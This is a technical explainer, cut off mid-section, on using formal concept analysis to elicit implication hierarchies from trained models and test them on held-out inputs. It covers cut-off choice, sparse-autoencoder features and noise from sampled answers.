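# Testing an elicited implication hierarchy against a model's behaviour on new inputs

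## What an implication hierarchy says about a model

A trained model, such as a language model or an image classifier, sorts its inputs into categories, many of which nobody designed. Some of these categories lie inside others. For example, a language model's category of birds lies inside its category of animals if the rule "whatever the model treats as a bird, it also treats as an animal" holds. A list of such rules describes a hierarchy of the model's categories without explaining how the model works inside.

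Nobody can run a model on every possible input, so researchers obtain the list by questioning a person who knows the model well, or the model itself. The finished list covers far more inputs than anyone looked at while making it. It therefore amounts to a prediction, which new inputs can show to be wrong. Formal concept analysis, a branch of the mathematics of ordered sets, provides the exact definitions needed for such a test.

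### From a table to categories

The starting point is a table with one row per input and one column per attribute. An attribute is a yes-or-no property that the model assigns to an input or withholds from it. Borchmann (2018), in *A General Form of Attribute Exploration*, defines this table, the *formal context*, as a triple (G, M, I), where G is the set of objects (here the inputs), M is the set of attributes, and I records which object has which attribute. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, filled such tables from masked language models, which learn by restoring blanked-out words. They gave the models templates such as "… is an animal that can …" and read off the probabilities of the possible fillings. Converting these probabilities to yes or no requires a threshold, which introduces further errors. The small table below is for an invented model and six inputs, and its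 crosses are given directly rather than derived from probabilities.

| Input | bird | animal | feathers | flies | lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eagle | × | × | × | × | × |
| penguin | × | × | × | | × |
| bat | | × | | × | |
| trout | | × | | | × |
| aeroplane | | | | × | |
| teapot | | | | | |

A *concept* is a set of inputs paired with a set of attributes, where the attributes are all those the inputs share and the inputs are all those that have every one of the attributes. The inputs are the concept's extent and the attributes its intent. For example, the inputs with feathers are eagle and penguin, and the attributes they share are bird, animal, feathers and lays eggs. No other input has all four attributes, so these two sets form a concept. The table has seven concepts.

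| Inputs in the concept | Attributes they all share |
|---|---|
| all six | none |
| eagle, penguin, bat, trout | animal |
| eagle, bat, aeroplane | flies |
| eagle, penguin, trout | animal, lays eggs |
| eagle, bat | animal, flies |
| eagle, penguin | bird, animal, feathers, lays eggs |
| eagle | all five |

One concept lies below another when its inputs are a subset of the other's or, equivalently, when its attributes include all of the other's. Ordered this way, the seven concepts form the *concept lattice*. In a lattice, any two concepts have a most general concept below both and a most specific concept above both. For example, the most general concept below both egg-laying animals and flying animals contains only the eagle, and the most specific concept above both is animals. A concept doesn't need a name. English has no common word for flying animals, and Xiong and Staab give the example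 of birds that swim and hunt. This is much of the method's appeal for studying models, whose categories may not correspond to existing words.

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, argues that the vectors language models use to represent words encode concept lattices, with a direction for each attribute and a threshold along it. The thresholds produce a yes-or-no table, and every such table has a lattice, even a table filled in by coin tosses. The existence of a lattice is therefore not itself a discovery. We learn about the model from which implications hold in the table and whether they still hold when new rows are added.

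### Implications and the canonical basis

An *implication* A → B, with premise A and conclusion B, holds in a context if every input with all the attributes in A also has all those in B. An input that lacks an attribute in A cannot be a counterexample, so the teapot, which has no attributes, is compatible with any implication whose premise contains at least one attribute.

Five attributes allow 1,024 possible implications, since the number is 2 to the power of twice the number of attributes (Rudolph and Sertkaya, 2011, *Attribute Exploration*). Most are trivial (bird → bird) or follow from others, and a short list can represent all those that hold. The *closure* of a set of attributes under such a list is the set produced by adding the conclusion of every implication whose premise the set contains, and repeating until nothing new is added. An implication A → B follows from the list exactly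 when the closure of A contains B.

Among all the lists that generate the same implications, one stands out because no other is shorter. It is the *canonical basis*, also known as the Duquenne–Guigues basis or stem base. For the animal table it consists of four implications:

- bird → animal, feathers, lays eggs
- feathers → bird, animal, lays eggs
- lays eggs → animal
- animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers

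The premises are the pseudo-intents of the table. A set of attributes is a pseudo-intent if it is not the intent of a concept but contains the closure of every smaller pseudo-intent inside it. The empty set is an intent because the teapot has none of the attributes. {animal} and {flies} are also intents. {bird}, {feathers} and {lays eggs} are not, because each implies other attributes, and these sets are the three one-attribute premises. {flies, lays eggs} is not an intent either, but it fails the second condition because it lacks "animal", which "lays eggs" implies. {animal, flies, lays eggs} meets both conditions. Only the eagle has all three attributes, so the closure of this set is all five attributes. No other set meets both conditions.

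The last premise includes "animal", which looks redundant because "lays eggs" already implies it. *Attribute exploration*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Kassel, notes the same oddity in another example and explains that premises in the canonical basis tend to be large. The shorter rule flies + lays eggs → bird is not on the list but follows from it in two steps. It is a *derived implication*, so nobody asked an oracle about it, and it is exactly as reliable as the rules used to derive it.

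Implications also cannot express some rules, such as "whatever flies is an animal or a machine". As a result, Borchmann and Ganter (2015) point out in *Abstract Attribute Exploration with Partial Object Descriptions*, if a set of implications allows two combinations of attributes, it must also allow the combination of attributes they share. The bat's row and the trout's row share only "animal", so the list has to permit an input that is an animal and nothing else, although the table has no such row. A list can therefore be true of a model on every input and still leave out part of its behaviour. The strongest list that is true of the model on every input is its *Horn envelope*.

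### What a butterfly does

Suppose someone runs the invented model on "butterfly", and it assigns animal, flies and lays eggs, but neither bird nor feathers. The butterfly satisfies the premise of animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers but not its conclusion, so it is a *counterexample* and the implication is false of the model. The derived rule flies + lays eggs → bird is false for the same reason.

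The implications from bird, from feathers and from lays eggs still hold after the butterfly is added, and these three form the canonical basis of the enlarged table. In the six-row table, the only intent that contained animal, flies and lays eggs was the full set of five attributes, so the hierarchy allowed no flying egg-layer that was not a bird. With the butterfly, {animal, flies, lays eggs} becomes an intent, shared by eagle and butterfly, and the lattice now has eight concepts. The model had presumably made this distinction all along, but the six inputs had not revealed it.

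Real tables have the same weakness. The lecture slides *Query Learning and Attribute Exploration* (Obiedkov, 2016) derive the canonical basis from a table of eight European countries, and one of its implications is that members of the EU belong to NATO. This holds for those eight countries but not in general, since Ireland and Austria are in the EU but not in NATO.

### How exploration produces the list

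*Attribute exploration* finds the canonical basis when the full table isn't available. It needs an *oracle*, a person or system that can answer questions about the full table. The procedure keeps a working table, which may start empty, and a list of accepted implications. It picks the next set of attributes that the accepted implications leave unchanged and finds all the attributes shared by the working-table rows that contain that set. It then asks the oracle whether every row of the full table that contains the set also has those shared attributes. If the oracle confirms this, the implication joins the list. Otherwise the oracle supplies a counterexample, which becomes a new row in the working table, and the procedure computes a weaker conclusion from the enlarged table and asks again. It stops when every implication that holds in the working table already follows from the list.

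Starting from nothing, with an oracle who has only the six original inputs in mind, the animal example takes nine questions.

| Proposed implication | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| every input has all five attributes | no: teapot |
| lays eggs → all the others | no: trout |
| lays eggs → animal | yes |
| flies → all the others | no: aeroplane |
| feathers → all the others | no: penguin |
| feathers → bird, animal, lays eggs | yes |
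| animal → lays eggs | no: bat |
| animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers | yes |
| bird → animal, feathers, lays eggs | yes |

The four confirmed implications are the canonical basis. Borchmann states that, for any finite set of attributes, the procedure always ends, the accepted implications generate every implication the oracle would confirm, and no smaller set would generate them all.

The eagle never appears in this run. When the procedure proposed animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers, its working table held no input with all three attributes of the premise, and therefore no counterexample. The oracle's "yes" was the only evidence for the implication. In general, when no input in the table has all the attributes of a premise, exploration proposes the strongest conclusion available and relies on the oracle to supply any counterexample, such as the butterfly in this case.

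### Who answers, and about what

In the literature on exploration, the oracle is usually an expert on a subject such as geometry, natural numbers or the vocabulary of several languages. For a trained model, the oracle could be a human expert who has worked with the model and can report how it behaves, or it could be the model itself.

In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) took the second route with four BERT-family language models. They used a procedure from computational learning theory that is related to attribute exploration. Each input was a combination of a period of birth, a continent, an occupation and a gender. A program turned the first three into a sentence with a blank for the pronoun, and the model counted as accepting the combination if it filled the blank with the pronoun for the stated gender. It is easy to test a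 network on single cases like these, but there is no direct way to ask it whether a whole list of rules is right, so Blum and colleagues checked the list against random batches of inputs.

With the largest budget of questions, five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. One was that no nurse is male, and another that no mathematician is female. Both are false of people. The data behind the study include a male nurse, born in Germany in 1905, for whom the predicted pronoun was "She" with probability 0.79 and "He" with 0.07. But the rules may well describe the models correctly, and Blum and colleagues wanted to expose the models' bias.

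"Birds are animals" is a claim about the world, and only a bird that is not an animal would refute it. "What the model calls a bird, it also calls an animal" is a claim about the model, so it needs a different test. If the model labels a toy kite a bird but not an animal, the claim is false, even though the kite isn't a bird. The implications tested here are all of this second kind, so they can be false even when the matching claims about the world are true.

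The model can also act as oracle in two ways. One can ask it the general question, whether all birds are animals, or have it judge robins and kites one at a time and look at the resulting rows. The two methods can give different answers. In the experiments of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but often failed when they had to classify, produce or edit examples of the concepts they had defined. A model's agreement with a general statement is therefore weak evidence about its rows, which are what an implication describes.

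### Why a confirmed implication still needs a test

A human expert on a model usually learned about birds before studying the model. If asked whether everything the model calls a bird also gets the label "lays eggs", the expert will be tempted to answer from knowledge of birds. The answer will often be right, because models learn much of what is true. It will be wrong where the model's labels don't match the facts, and those are the cases that someone studying the model most wants to find.

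Even an expert who keeps to the model can only answer from the cases that come to mind. In the worked example in *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017), an expert confirms that whatever can move underwater can also move by water, reasoning that submarines are the only underwater transport. A diving bell, which goes down and up on a cable, may be a counterexample. The Kassel notes cover the possible positions of two equal squares, a domain that is easy to survey, but the exploration still turns up an arrangement that whoever drew up the initial table had apparently overlooked. Obiedkov's slides include the question of whether any word for "empty" covers both a hollow sphere and an empty room. The recorded answer is "Probably, no", but an implication list has no way to record that uncertainty.

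The theory assumes that such lapses don't happen. According to *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* (2021), the basic method requires an all-knowing expert. *Towards Collaborative Conceptual Exploration* (2017) treats it as impractical to require that the expert master every attribute and every possible object, and uses variants of the method that accept partly described counterexamples. These variants spare the expert from filling in whole rows, but they still miss any counterexample that nobody thinks of. This is the main reason to search for counterexamples by machine.

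The oracle may also contradict itself. Borchmann's guarantee holds only if the oracle never gives a counterexample that violates an implication it has confirmed, and Borchmann and Ganter call the assumption of a consistent expert "probably unrealistic". Recent results for language models support their view. In *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, Yang and Lee (2026) used three small language models as oracles on the symptoms of rare diseases of movement coordination, with medical texts supplied for each question. In runs that began with twenty symptoms, the models accepted 172 to 544 implications, and the logs contain 57 to 132 contradictions per run, in which a disease already in the table violated an implication already accepted. The system corrected at most eight table entries in a run and did not systematically withdraw the implications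 concerned. Of the accepted implications that Yang and Lee could score against a curated reference table, 15 to 57 per cent were correct.

That last figure concerns claims about diseases, and part of the shortfall comes from texts that omit symptoms listed in the reference table. It does not carry over to claims about a model. The contradictions do carry over, because an oracle that confirms a rule and then supplies a row that breaks it has failed, whatever the rule is about. These were small models, and stronger ones may do better, but a log without contradictions would still not rule out a counterexample nobody thought of, like the butterfly.

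### Counting violations

Testing means running the model on *held-out inputs*, which played no part in producing or revising the list, and counting. Some of the vocabulary comes from association-rule mining, the branch of data analysis that looks for patterns such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter". For an implication A → B and a given set of inputs:

- *premise support* is the share of all inputs that have every attribute in A;
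- *support* is the share of all inputs that have every attribute in A and in B;
- *confidence* is support divided by premise support, in other words the share of premise-satisfying inputs that also have the conclusion;
- *violation rate* is one minus confidence;
- *violation share* is the number of counterexamples divided by the number of all inputs.

An input that lacks several attributes of the conclusion still counts as one counterexample. With the butterfly as a seventh row, the animal table gives these values, including those for one rule, animal → lays eggs, that exploration had rejected because of the bat:

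| Implication | Premise support | Support | Confidence | Violation rate | Violation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lays eggs → animal | 4/7 | 4/7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| animal → lays eggs | 5/7 | 4/7 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| animal + flies + lays eggs → bird, feathers | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/7 |

The two false implications have one counterexample each, so they have the same violation share. Yet animal → lays eggs is right about four of the five animals, while the rule about flying egg-layers is right about only one of the two inputs it applies to. The violation share equals premise support multiplied by violation rate, so a rule with a rare premise can have a tiny violation share and still be wrong about half the inputs it applies to. Adding inputs that don't satisfy the premise also lowers the violation share. If we add 93 teapots to the seven rows, the violation share of the flying-egg-layer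 rule drops from 1/7 to 1/100, while its violation rate stays at 1/2.

The violation rate is also limited, because it is undefined when no input meets the implication's premise. The exploration collected five rows, and none described an animal that flies and lays eggs, so premise support was zero and both confidence and the violation rate were undefined. The implication still held logically in those rows, as any implication does when nothing meets its premise. A held-out set with no flying egg-layers would also leave the rule untested, even if it contained thousands of inputs.

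## Turning continuous model outputs into yes-or-no attributes

Models usually output numbers rather than crosses. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could fill a blank or come next. An image classifier gives each label a score, and the units inside a network take values such as 0.03 or 7.4. Even a plain "yes" to "Is a bat a bird?" comes from a probability of "yes" and a probability of "no", and the model may answer differently if asked again. Whoever runs the test must therefore choose a cut-off above which a number counts as a cross in the table. Each violation rate applies only to the cut-off used, and a different cut-off can change whether an implication holds.

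### From a filled blank to a cross

The sentence patterns that Xiong and Staab gave their models have one slot for the input and one for the attribute. They fill one slot and record the probability that the model gives to each candidate for the other. They use three patterns per subject and combine the three probabilities by taking their average or their maximum. Then they rescale. If p is the combined probability in a cell, and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest in the table, the cell gets a cross when

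(log p − log p_min) / (log p_max − log p_min) > α

where α is the cut-off. Without the rescaling few cells would get a cross, because the model spreads its probability over a whole vocabulary.

The scores were compared with three tables of facts to see whether they recover known categories. The task was to predict which concepts each input belongs to. The predictions were evaluated by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted memberships that are correct) and recall (the share of correct memberships that were predicted). The baseline measures only how close the model's internal vectors for the input and the attribute are to each other.

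| Table | Inputs × attributes | Cells with a cross | Best F1 | Baseline, same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| regions and official languages | 165 × 45 | 2.59% | 0.709 (BERT-large, maximum) | 0.231 |
| animals and behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | 0.651 (distilled BERT, average) | 0.292 |
| diseases and symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.76% | 0.611 (BioBERT, maximum) | 0.345 |

The choice between average and maximum can greatly affect the F1 score. For distilled BERT on the languages table, the average gives 0.249 and the maximum 0.703. The pattern method also doesn't always beat the baseline. With BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical texts, the baseline reaches 0.632 on animals and the pattern method at most 0.631.

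The behaviours in the animal table are several tokens long and the animals' names are only one, so the method has to fill in the behaviour and read off the probabilities of the names. These probabilities are also flawed as judgements, because a rare animal's name probably gets a low probability after any behaviour. With the same cut-off for every animal, a rare animal's row may come out empty, like the teapot's. Rare inputs would then never supply counterexamples, even though they are where one would most like to look for them. Dividing each name's probability by its probability in a neutral sentence should correct at least part of this.

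Xiong and Staab found that the cut-off that best matched the facts about languages, animals and diseases was about 0.6 for the rescaling above and about 0.5 for an alternative that passes each cell through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. Matching the facts suited their question, which was whether these models had learned them. It is the wrong target for testing claims about a model, because a cut-off tuned to match the facts will tend to hide the places where the model departs from them.

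### A scale that moves

The minimum and maximum in the formula come from the whole table, so adding rows can change the crosses in old rows. Rearranged, the formula gives a cell a cross when log p exceeds an effective cut-off of (1 − α) log p_min + α log p_max. Suppose the logarithms in the elicitation table run from −12 to −2 and α is 0.6. The effective cut-off is 0.4 × (−12) + 0.6 × (−2) = −6, so a cell at −5.8 gets a cross. If a held-out input adds a cell at −1, the effective cut-off rises to −5.4 and the old cell loses its cross, although the model's output for it hasn't changed. If the held-out cell is at −14 instead, the effective cut-off falls to −6.8 and any old cells between −6.8 and −6 gain crosses.

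This would invalidate a test, because the implications would describe a table that no longer exists. Freezing p_min and p_max at their values in the elicitation table avoids the problem. Some held-out scores will then fall below 0 or above 1, but this is harmless because the scores are only compared with α.

A sigmoid applied to each cell separately avoids the problem. Xiong and Staab prefer the min-max scale because raising its cut-off above the optimum reduces performance only slightly. But neither scale changes the order of the cells, since one takes logarithms and rescales every cell with the same constants and the other applies the same sigmoid to every cell. Sweeping the cut-off α across its full range therefore produces the same sequence of tables on both scales, but at different values of α. The apparent robustness comes from how the min-max scale spaces those tables, and cut-offs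 of 0.5 and 0.6 may give nearly the same table. It is more informative to report the raw probability at the cut-off and the share of cells that pass it.

### Newer models and internal values

All the models in that study belong to the BERT family, which dates from 2018. Most current language models predict only the next token, so the blank must come at the end of the sentence, which Xiong and Staab warn may not suit every subject. Xiong used three newer but still small models, LLaMA 3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and read the attributes from their internal vectors instead of from token probabilities. GPT-4o labelled which things have which attributes. For each attribute, Xiong computed the direction that best separates the words labelled "yes" from those labelled "no" and put the cut-off halfway between the two groups' average positions along it. The cut-offs were therefore again fitted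 to a description of the world, in this case GPT-4o's. The resulting tables matched the labels with F1 scores of 82 to 83 per cent on animals and 70 to 72 per cent on events.

A cut-off that suits one network can be useless for another. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, turned each neuron in the last hidden layer of an image classifier into two attributes, "above the cut-off" and "at or below it". They then measured how often a simple nearest-match rule picked the same label as the network. They trained fruit-recognition networks with the tanh activation function, whose values range from −1 to 1. With a cut-off at zero, the rule agreed with these networks on about 94 to 98 per cent of images. Zero also worked better than cut-offs based on means, medians or separate medians for each neuron. The same approach failed badly on networks with ReLU activations, which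 are never negative. For ResNet152V2, agreement fell from 99.9 per cent with the raw values to 0.0 per cent with the yes-or-no attributes.

### What moving a cut-off does to an implication

An input is a counterexample to an implication a → b when its score for a reaches the cut-off for a and its score for b falls short of the cut-off for b. Raising the premise's cut-off can only remove counterexamples, but it also removes inputs that satisfied the premise and obeyed the rule, so premise support falls. Raising the conclusion's cut-off can only add counterexamples. Premise support stays the same, so the violation rate cannot fall.

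An attribute is usually the conclusion of one implication and the premise of another. A stricter cut-off for "animal" makes bird → animal harder to satisfy and animal → breathes easier, so nobody can tune the cut-offs to favour every implication. A false cross in the premise or a missing cross in the conclusion can create a counterexample, while a missing cross in the premise or a false one in the conclusion can hide one. The midpoint cut-off that Xiong uses is best only if false and missing crosses are equally harmful.

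If all attributes share one cut-off t, an input breaks a → b exactly when its score for b is below t and its score for a is at least t. The implication therefore holds at every cut-off if and only if no input scores lower on b than on a. When a premise or conclusion has several attributes, its score is the lowest of theirs, since an input has all of them exactly when the lowest score is at least t.

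Here are five invented inputs with their scores:

| Input | bird | animal | lays eggs | Attributes at 0.5 | Attributes at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | all three | all three |
| penguin | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | all three | all three |
| bat | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | animal | animal |
| snail | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 | animal, lays eggs | lays eggs |
| toy kite | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | bird | none |

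| Implication | At 0.5 | At 0.7 | Cut-offs that break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| bird → animal | fails for 1 of 3 (toy kite) | holds for 2 | above 0.40, up to 0.60 |
| lays eggs → animal | holds for 3 | fails for 1 of 3 (snail) | above 0.65, up to 0.75 |
| animal + lays eggs → bird | fails for 1 of 3 (snail) | holds for 2 | above 0.05, up to 0.65; above 0.80, up to 0.85 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 restores one sensible rule, breaks another, and introduces the rule that every egg-laying animal is a bird, which looks false. A cut-off of 0.62 gives a tidier table than either value, with birds a subset of egg-layers and egg-layers a subset of animals. Anyone who chose the cut-off after looking at the scores would be tempted to choose 0.62.

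With the same scores, raising only the premise's cut-off can move the violation rate either way. Consider animal → lays eggs with the cut-off for "lays eggs" fixed at 0.5. When the cut-off for "animal" is also 0.5, four inputs satisfy the premise and the bat is the only counterexample, so the rate is 1/4. Raising the "animal" cut-off to 0.7 excludes the snail, which satisfied the rule, and the rate rises to 1/3.

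The number of concepts also goes up and down as the threshold rises. At 0 every input has every attribute, so there is only one concept. There are five at 0.5, four at 0.7 and three at 0.78, where the snail has lost its last attribute. At 0.82 there are four again, because the penguin no longer counts as a bird but still counts as an egg-laying animal. The size of a lattice is therefore poor evidence of how finely a model divides its inputs. Hirth and Hanika treat this size as an upper bound on the number of concepts a network has learned. For five fruit classifiers, each with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer, the bound is between 126,487 and 134,100 concepts, or between 5,200 and 6,573 without the "at or below" attributes.

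### Reporting results that depend on a cut-off

An experimenter should at least fix the cut-offs, the sentence patterns, the method of combining those patterns, the rescaling constants and the rule for ties before running the model on any held-out input. This prevents the test results from influencing these choices, but it doesn't show whether the verdict depends on an arbitrary number.

Sweeping the cut-off shows where each implication holds. An input breaks an implication only at cut-offs between its scores for the premise and the conclusion, so it is enough to collect these intervals and report the cut-offs outside all of them, without rebuilding the table at every value. The report should also list how many inputs satisfy the premise at each cut-off, since at 0.99 almost every implication holds only for lack of such inputs. In the example, bird → animal fails only between 0.40 and 0.60,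 but this narrow range includes 0.5, the value most people would choose by default.

When each attribute has its own cut-off, a sweep needs a way to move all the cut-offs together. In Xiong's model, changing a single probability level, δ, does this. The model converts an input's distance d beyond an attribute's cut-off into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−kd)), where k sets how steeply the probability rises. The input gets a cross for that attribute if the probability is at least δ. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 moves every cut-off up by ln 9 / k, or about 2.2 / k.

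Calibration makes scores comparable across attributes, since 0.7 may mean one thing for "bird" and another for "lays eggs". After calibration, an attribute applies in 70 per cent of the cases where it scores 0.7. Because calibration adjusts each attribute's scale separately, it can change which of two attributes scores higher, and therefore which implications survive a common cut-off. It needs reference answers, and for claims about a model these should be the model's own considered judgements, such as its answers to direct questions about single inputs. Calibrating against an encyclopaedia would again shift the table towards the facts and away from the model's judgements.

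Another option is to leave borderline scores undecided. With an undecided band from 0.5 to 0.7, scores below the band count as "no" and scores above it as "yes". The toy kite is then only a possible counterexample to bird → animal, because its "bird" score is undecided, and the snail is only a possible counterexample to lays eggs → animal. Each implication gets a minimum and a maximum count of violations, here 0 and 1. Exploration methods that accept partly described inputs can work with inputs that have undecided attributes. A wide band can make any hierarchy appear to hold, so the results should include the share of undecided cells.

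### Graded implications

Fuzzy concept analysis drops the cut-off and lets an input have an attribute to a degree. *Attribute Dependencies for Data with Grades* (2014) sets out the algebra, in which an operation a → b gives the degree to which truth degree a implies truth degree b. The result is 1 exactly when a ≤ b. A common choice is Łukasiewicz's operation, min(1, 1 − a + b). The toy kite has "bird" to degree 0.60 and "animal" to degree 0.40, so "bird" implies "animal" to degree 1 − 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.80 for that input. The other four inputs give 1, and the implication's degree in the table is the lowest of the five, 0.80. The degree of "lays eggs" → "animal" is 0.90, which is the snail's value.

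These numbers carry the same information as the sweep. An implication is fully true in this sense exactly when no common cut-off breaks it. With Łukasiewicz's operation, the shortfall from 1 is the length of the longest interval of cut-offs over which a single input breaks the implication. This length is 0.20 for the kite and 0.10 for the snail.

Using degrees therefore offers only a modest gain over a well-reported sweep, and it has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the operation, and the choice changes the results. Gödel's, which returns b whenever a exceeds b, gives 0.40 and 0.65 in place of 0.80 and 0.90. Someone also has to choose how much partial membership in the premise counts, which *On minimal sets of graded attribute implications* (2014) treats as a parameter called a hedge. The options range from counting partial membership in proportion to counting only inputs that satisfy the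 premise completely. Under the strictest option, bird → animal would be trivially true, since no input in the example is a bird to degree 1. The oracle's task also grows, because five attributes allow 32 combinations when each is yes or no, and 3,125 when each has five degrees.

It is also unclear what the scores mean. A score of 0.60 for the kite may express the model's uncertainty about whether the kite is a bird, whereas in fuzzy logic it would mean that the kite is a bird to degree 0.60.

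### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a long list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input. Each number is the activation of one neuron, and researchers hope that each neuron stands for something recognisable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal context from these lists, with a cross wherever a neuron's activation is above zero. In a ReLU autoencoder, whether a neuron gets a cross depends only on its own score. In a Top-K autoencoder, the score must also be among the k highest for that input, so the cross depends on the other neurons' scores too.

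They call a group of neurons a unit, which fires when all its neurons fire, and define three ways for a unit to match a human concept:

- *Detection*: the unit fires on practically the whole concept, and perhaps on much else.
- *Separation*: the unit fires on every input in the concept and on no other input in the data.
- *Approximation*: the mismatch stays below a chosen error, measured over the whole space of possible internal states, including regions without data.

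A unit detects a concept if the implication concept → unit holds, and separates it if the converse holds too. Approximation is the degree to which both would hold beyond the data. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on images that included no tench, a kind of fish. The best ReLU unit still picked out tench with a precision of 0.94, but its recall was 0.61, so tench → unit failed for 39 per cent of the tench images.

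The language-model test used 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and 168,964 tokens sorted by first letter. Every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s", so the correct hierarchy is known. An implication from a two-letter prefix to the neuron for its first letter counted as holding if the neuron fired on at least half of the tokens with that prefix.

| Autoencoder | Active neurons per token | Implications that hold | Letters on which the letter neuron fires at least half the time |
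|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 4,000 neurons | 40 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Top-K, 65,000 neurons | 40 | 62% | 0.3 |
| Top-K, 65,000 neurons | 160 | 100% | 1.0 |
| Top-K, 65,000 neurons | 640 | 93% | 8.9 |
| ReLU, 65,000 neurons | 187 | 97% | 0.9 |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the autoencoder. An implication counts as holding here even if its violation rate is as high as one half. At 640 active neurons, most implications hold merely because a typical letter neuron fires on at least half the tokens for each of almost nine letters. This is the effect of a lower cut-off for the conclusion, which removes counterexamples but makes the rule less informative.

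The Top-K rule creates some of the counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues set k to 20 and looked at tokens where a narrower neuron fired and the letter neuron didn't. The letter neuron's score was positive on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, so ReLU's rule would have counted it as firing on most of them. Interventions are needed to test whether the language model uses such a neuron.

Tolerating exceptions also causes a problem for the closure operation. Zhang and colleagues count a neuron as covering a letter if it fires on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. Formal concept analysis would describe the letter by the set of inputs on which all its covering neurons fire. Different neurons miss different tokens, so this set leaves out more of the letter's tokens than any single neuron does. In 84 per cent of cases for Top-K autoencoders and 99 per cent for ReLU, the set contained less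 than 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the most specific covering neuron instead.

Even that neuron matched its letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The neuron for "b" typically also fires on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox", and seems to respond to a "b" near the start. A verbal rule for it scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The held-out sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group, which favours broad rules because it underweights the many tokens they wrongly include.

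## When the model's answers vary at random

Correcting the cut-offs doesn't remove every error from the table. If the software samples the model's answers and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the recorded answer will be "no" about one time in ten. Like a badly placed cut-off, these stray answers can create false counterexamples. Before counting violations, it helps to know how many would arise from unreliable answers alone.

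### Three reasons for an apparent counterexample

*Sampling randomness* is variation between answers to the identical question. *Sensitivity to paraphrase* means that the answer changes with the wording but stays the same when the same wording is repeated. In a *stable disagreement with the hierarchy*, the model assigns the premise but not the conclusion, no matter how often one asks or how one words the question.

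Asking each question in several wordings, several times each, separates the three. Here are invented counts of "yes" out of ten for a test of bird → animal:

| Input and attribute | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| penguin: bird | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| penguin: animal | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| robin: bird | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| robin: animal | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| toy kite: bird | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| toy kite: animal | 0 | 0 | 1 |

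The two "no" answers about the penguin are due to sampling randomness, but someone who asked only once might have gotten one of them. The model's answers about the robin break the rule only under the second wording, perhaps because that wording suggests mammals. The toy kite is a real counterexample.

Repeating one wording would never have exposed the problem with the robin. Setting the software to always choose the most probable answer doesn't help either. It removes most of the sampling randomness, so ten repeats almost always give the same answer, but the table still depends on the wording.

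For a one-word answer, the model's probabilities give the sampling error directly. If "yes" has probability 0.98, a sampled answer will be "no" 2 per cent of the time. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the answer then depends on which reasoning was sampled, so one has to repeat the question to estimate the error.

Because the implications are about the model and not about birds, an answer can be counted as an error when it differs from the model's usual answer, meaning the one it gives most often over a fixed set of wordings. An attribute's *false-positive rate* is the share of answers that are "yes" when the usual answer is "no", and its *false-negative rate* is the share that are "no" when the usual answer is "yes".

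### Estimating the error rates

Suppose 5 per cent of 100,000 inputs have an attribute, and each answer is wrong independently 2 per cent of the time. Three answers per input would give roughly these counts:

| "Yes" answers out of three | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4,707 |
| 2 | 400 |
| 1 | 5,480 |
| 0 | 89,413 |

The obvious method takes the majority answer as correct and counts the answers that differ from it. For the 5,107 inputs with a "yes" majority, 400 of the 15,320 answers were "no", which gives an estimated false-negative rate of 2.6 per cent. For the other inputs, 5,480 of the 284,680 answers were "yes", which gives an estimated false-positive rate of 1.9 per cent. The true value of both rates is 2 per cent. The first estimate is too high because about 112 of the 400 inputs with two "yes" answers don't have the attribute and received two wrong answers.

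A small model of the answers corrects this. Let p be the share of inputs with the attribute, f the false-positive rate and m the false-negative rate. The expected share of inputs with j "yes" answers out of three is

C(3, j) × [p (1 − m)^j m^(3−j) + (1 − p) f^j (1 − f)^(3−j)]

where C(3, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of three. The four shares add up to one, so they supply three independent equations for three unknowns, and solving them returns 5, 2 and 2 per cent. Two answers per input would supply only two equations.

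The calculation assumes one error rate for all inputs with the attribute and one for all inputs without it. Borderline inputs violate this assumption. If the model calls a toy kite a bird 55 per cent of the time, 45 per cent of its answers count as errors, while a robin may produce none. Ten or more repeats reveal such inputs, and their cells can stay undecided, like borderline scores. Felde and Stumme (2019) mark unknown cells with a question mark in *Interactive Collaborative Exploration using Incomplete Contexts*.

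The estimates apply to one model, one attribute and one way of asking. If every repeat uses the same wording, they capture only sampling randomness. If each repeat uses a wording drawn at random from the fixed set, the rates also include variation between paraphrases.

### The noise floor

The *noise floor* is the violation rate that unreliable recording alone would produce if the implication held exactly. It can be much higher than the error rate of a single answer.

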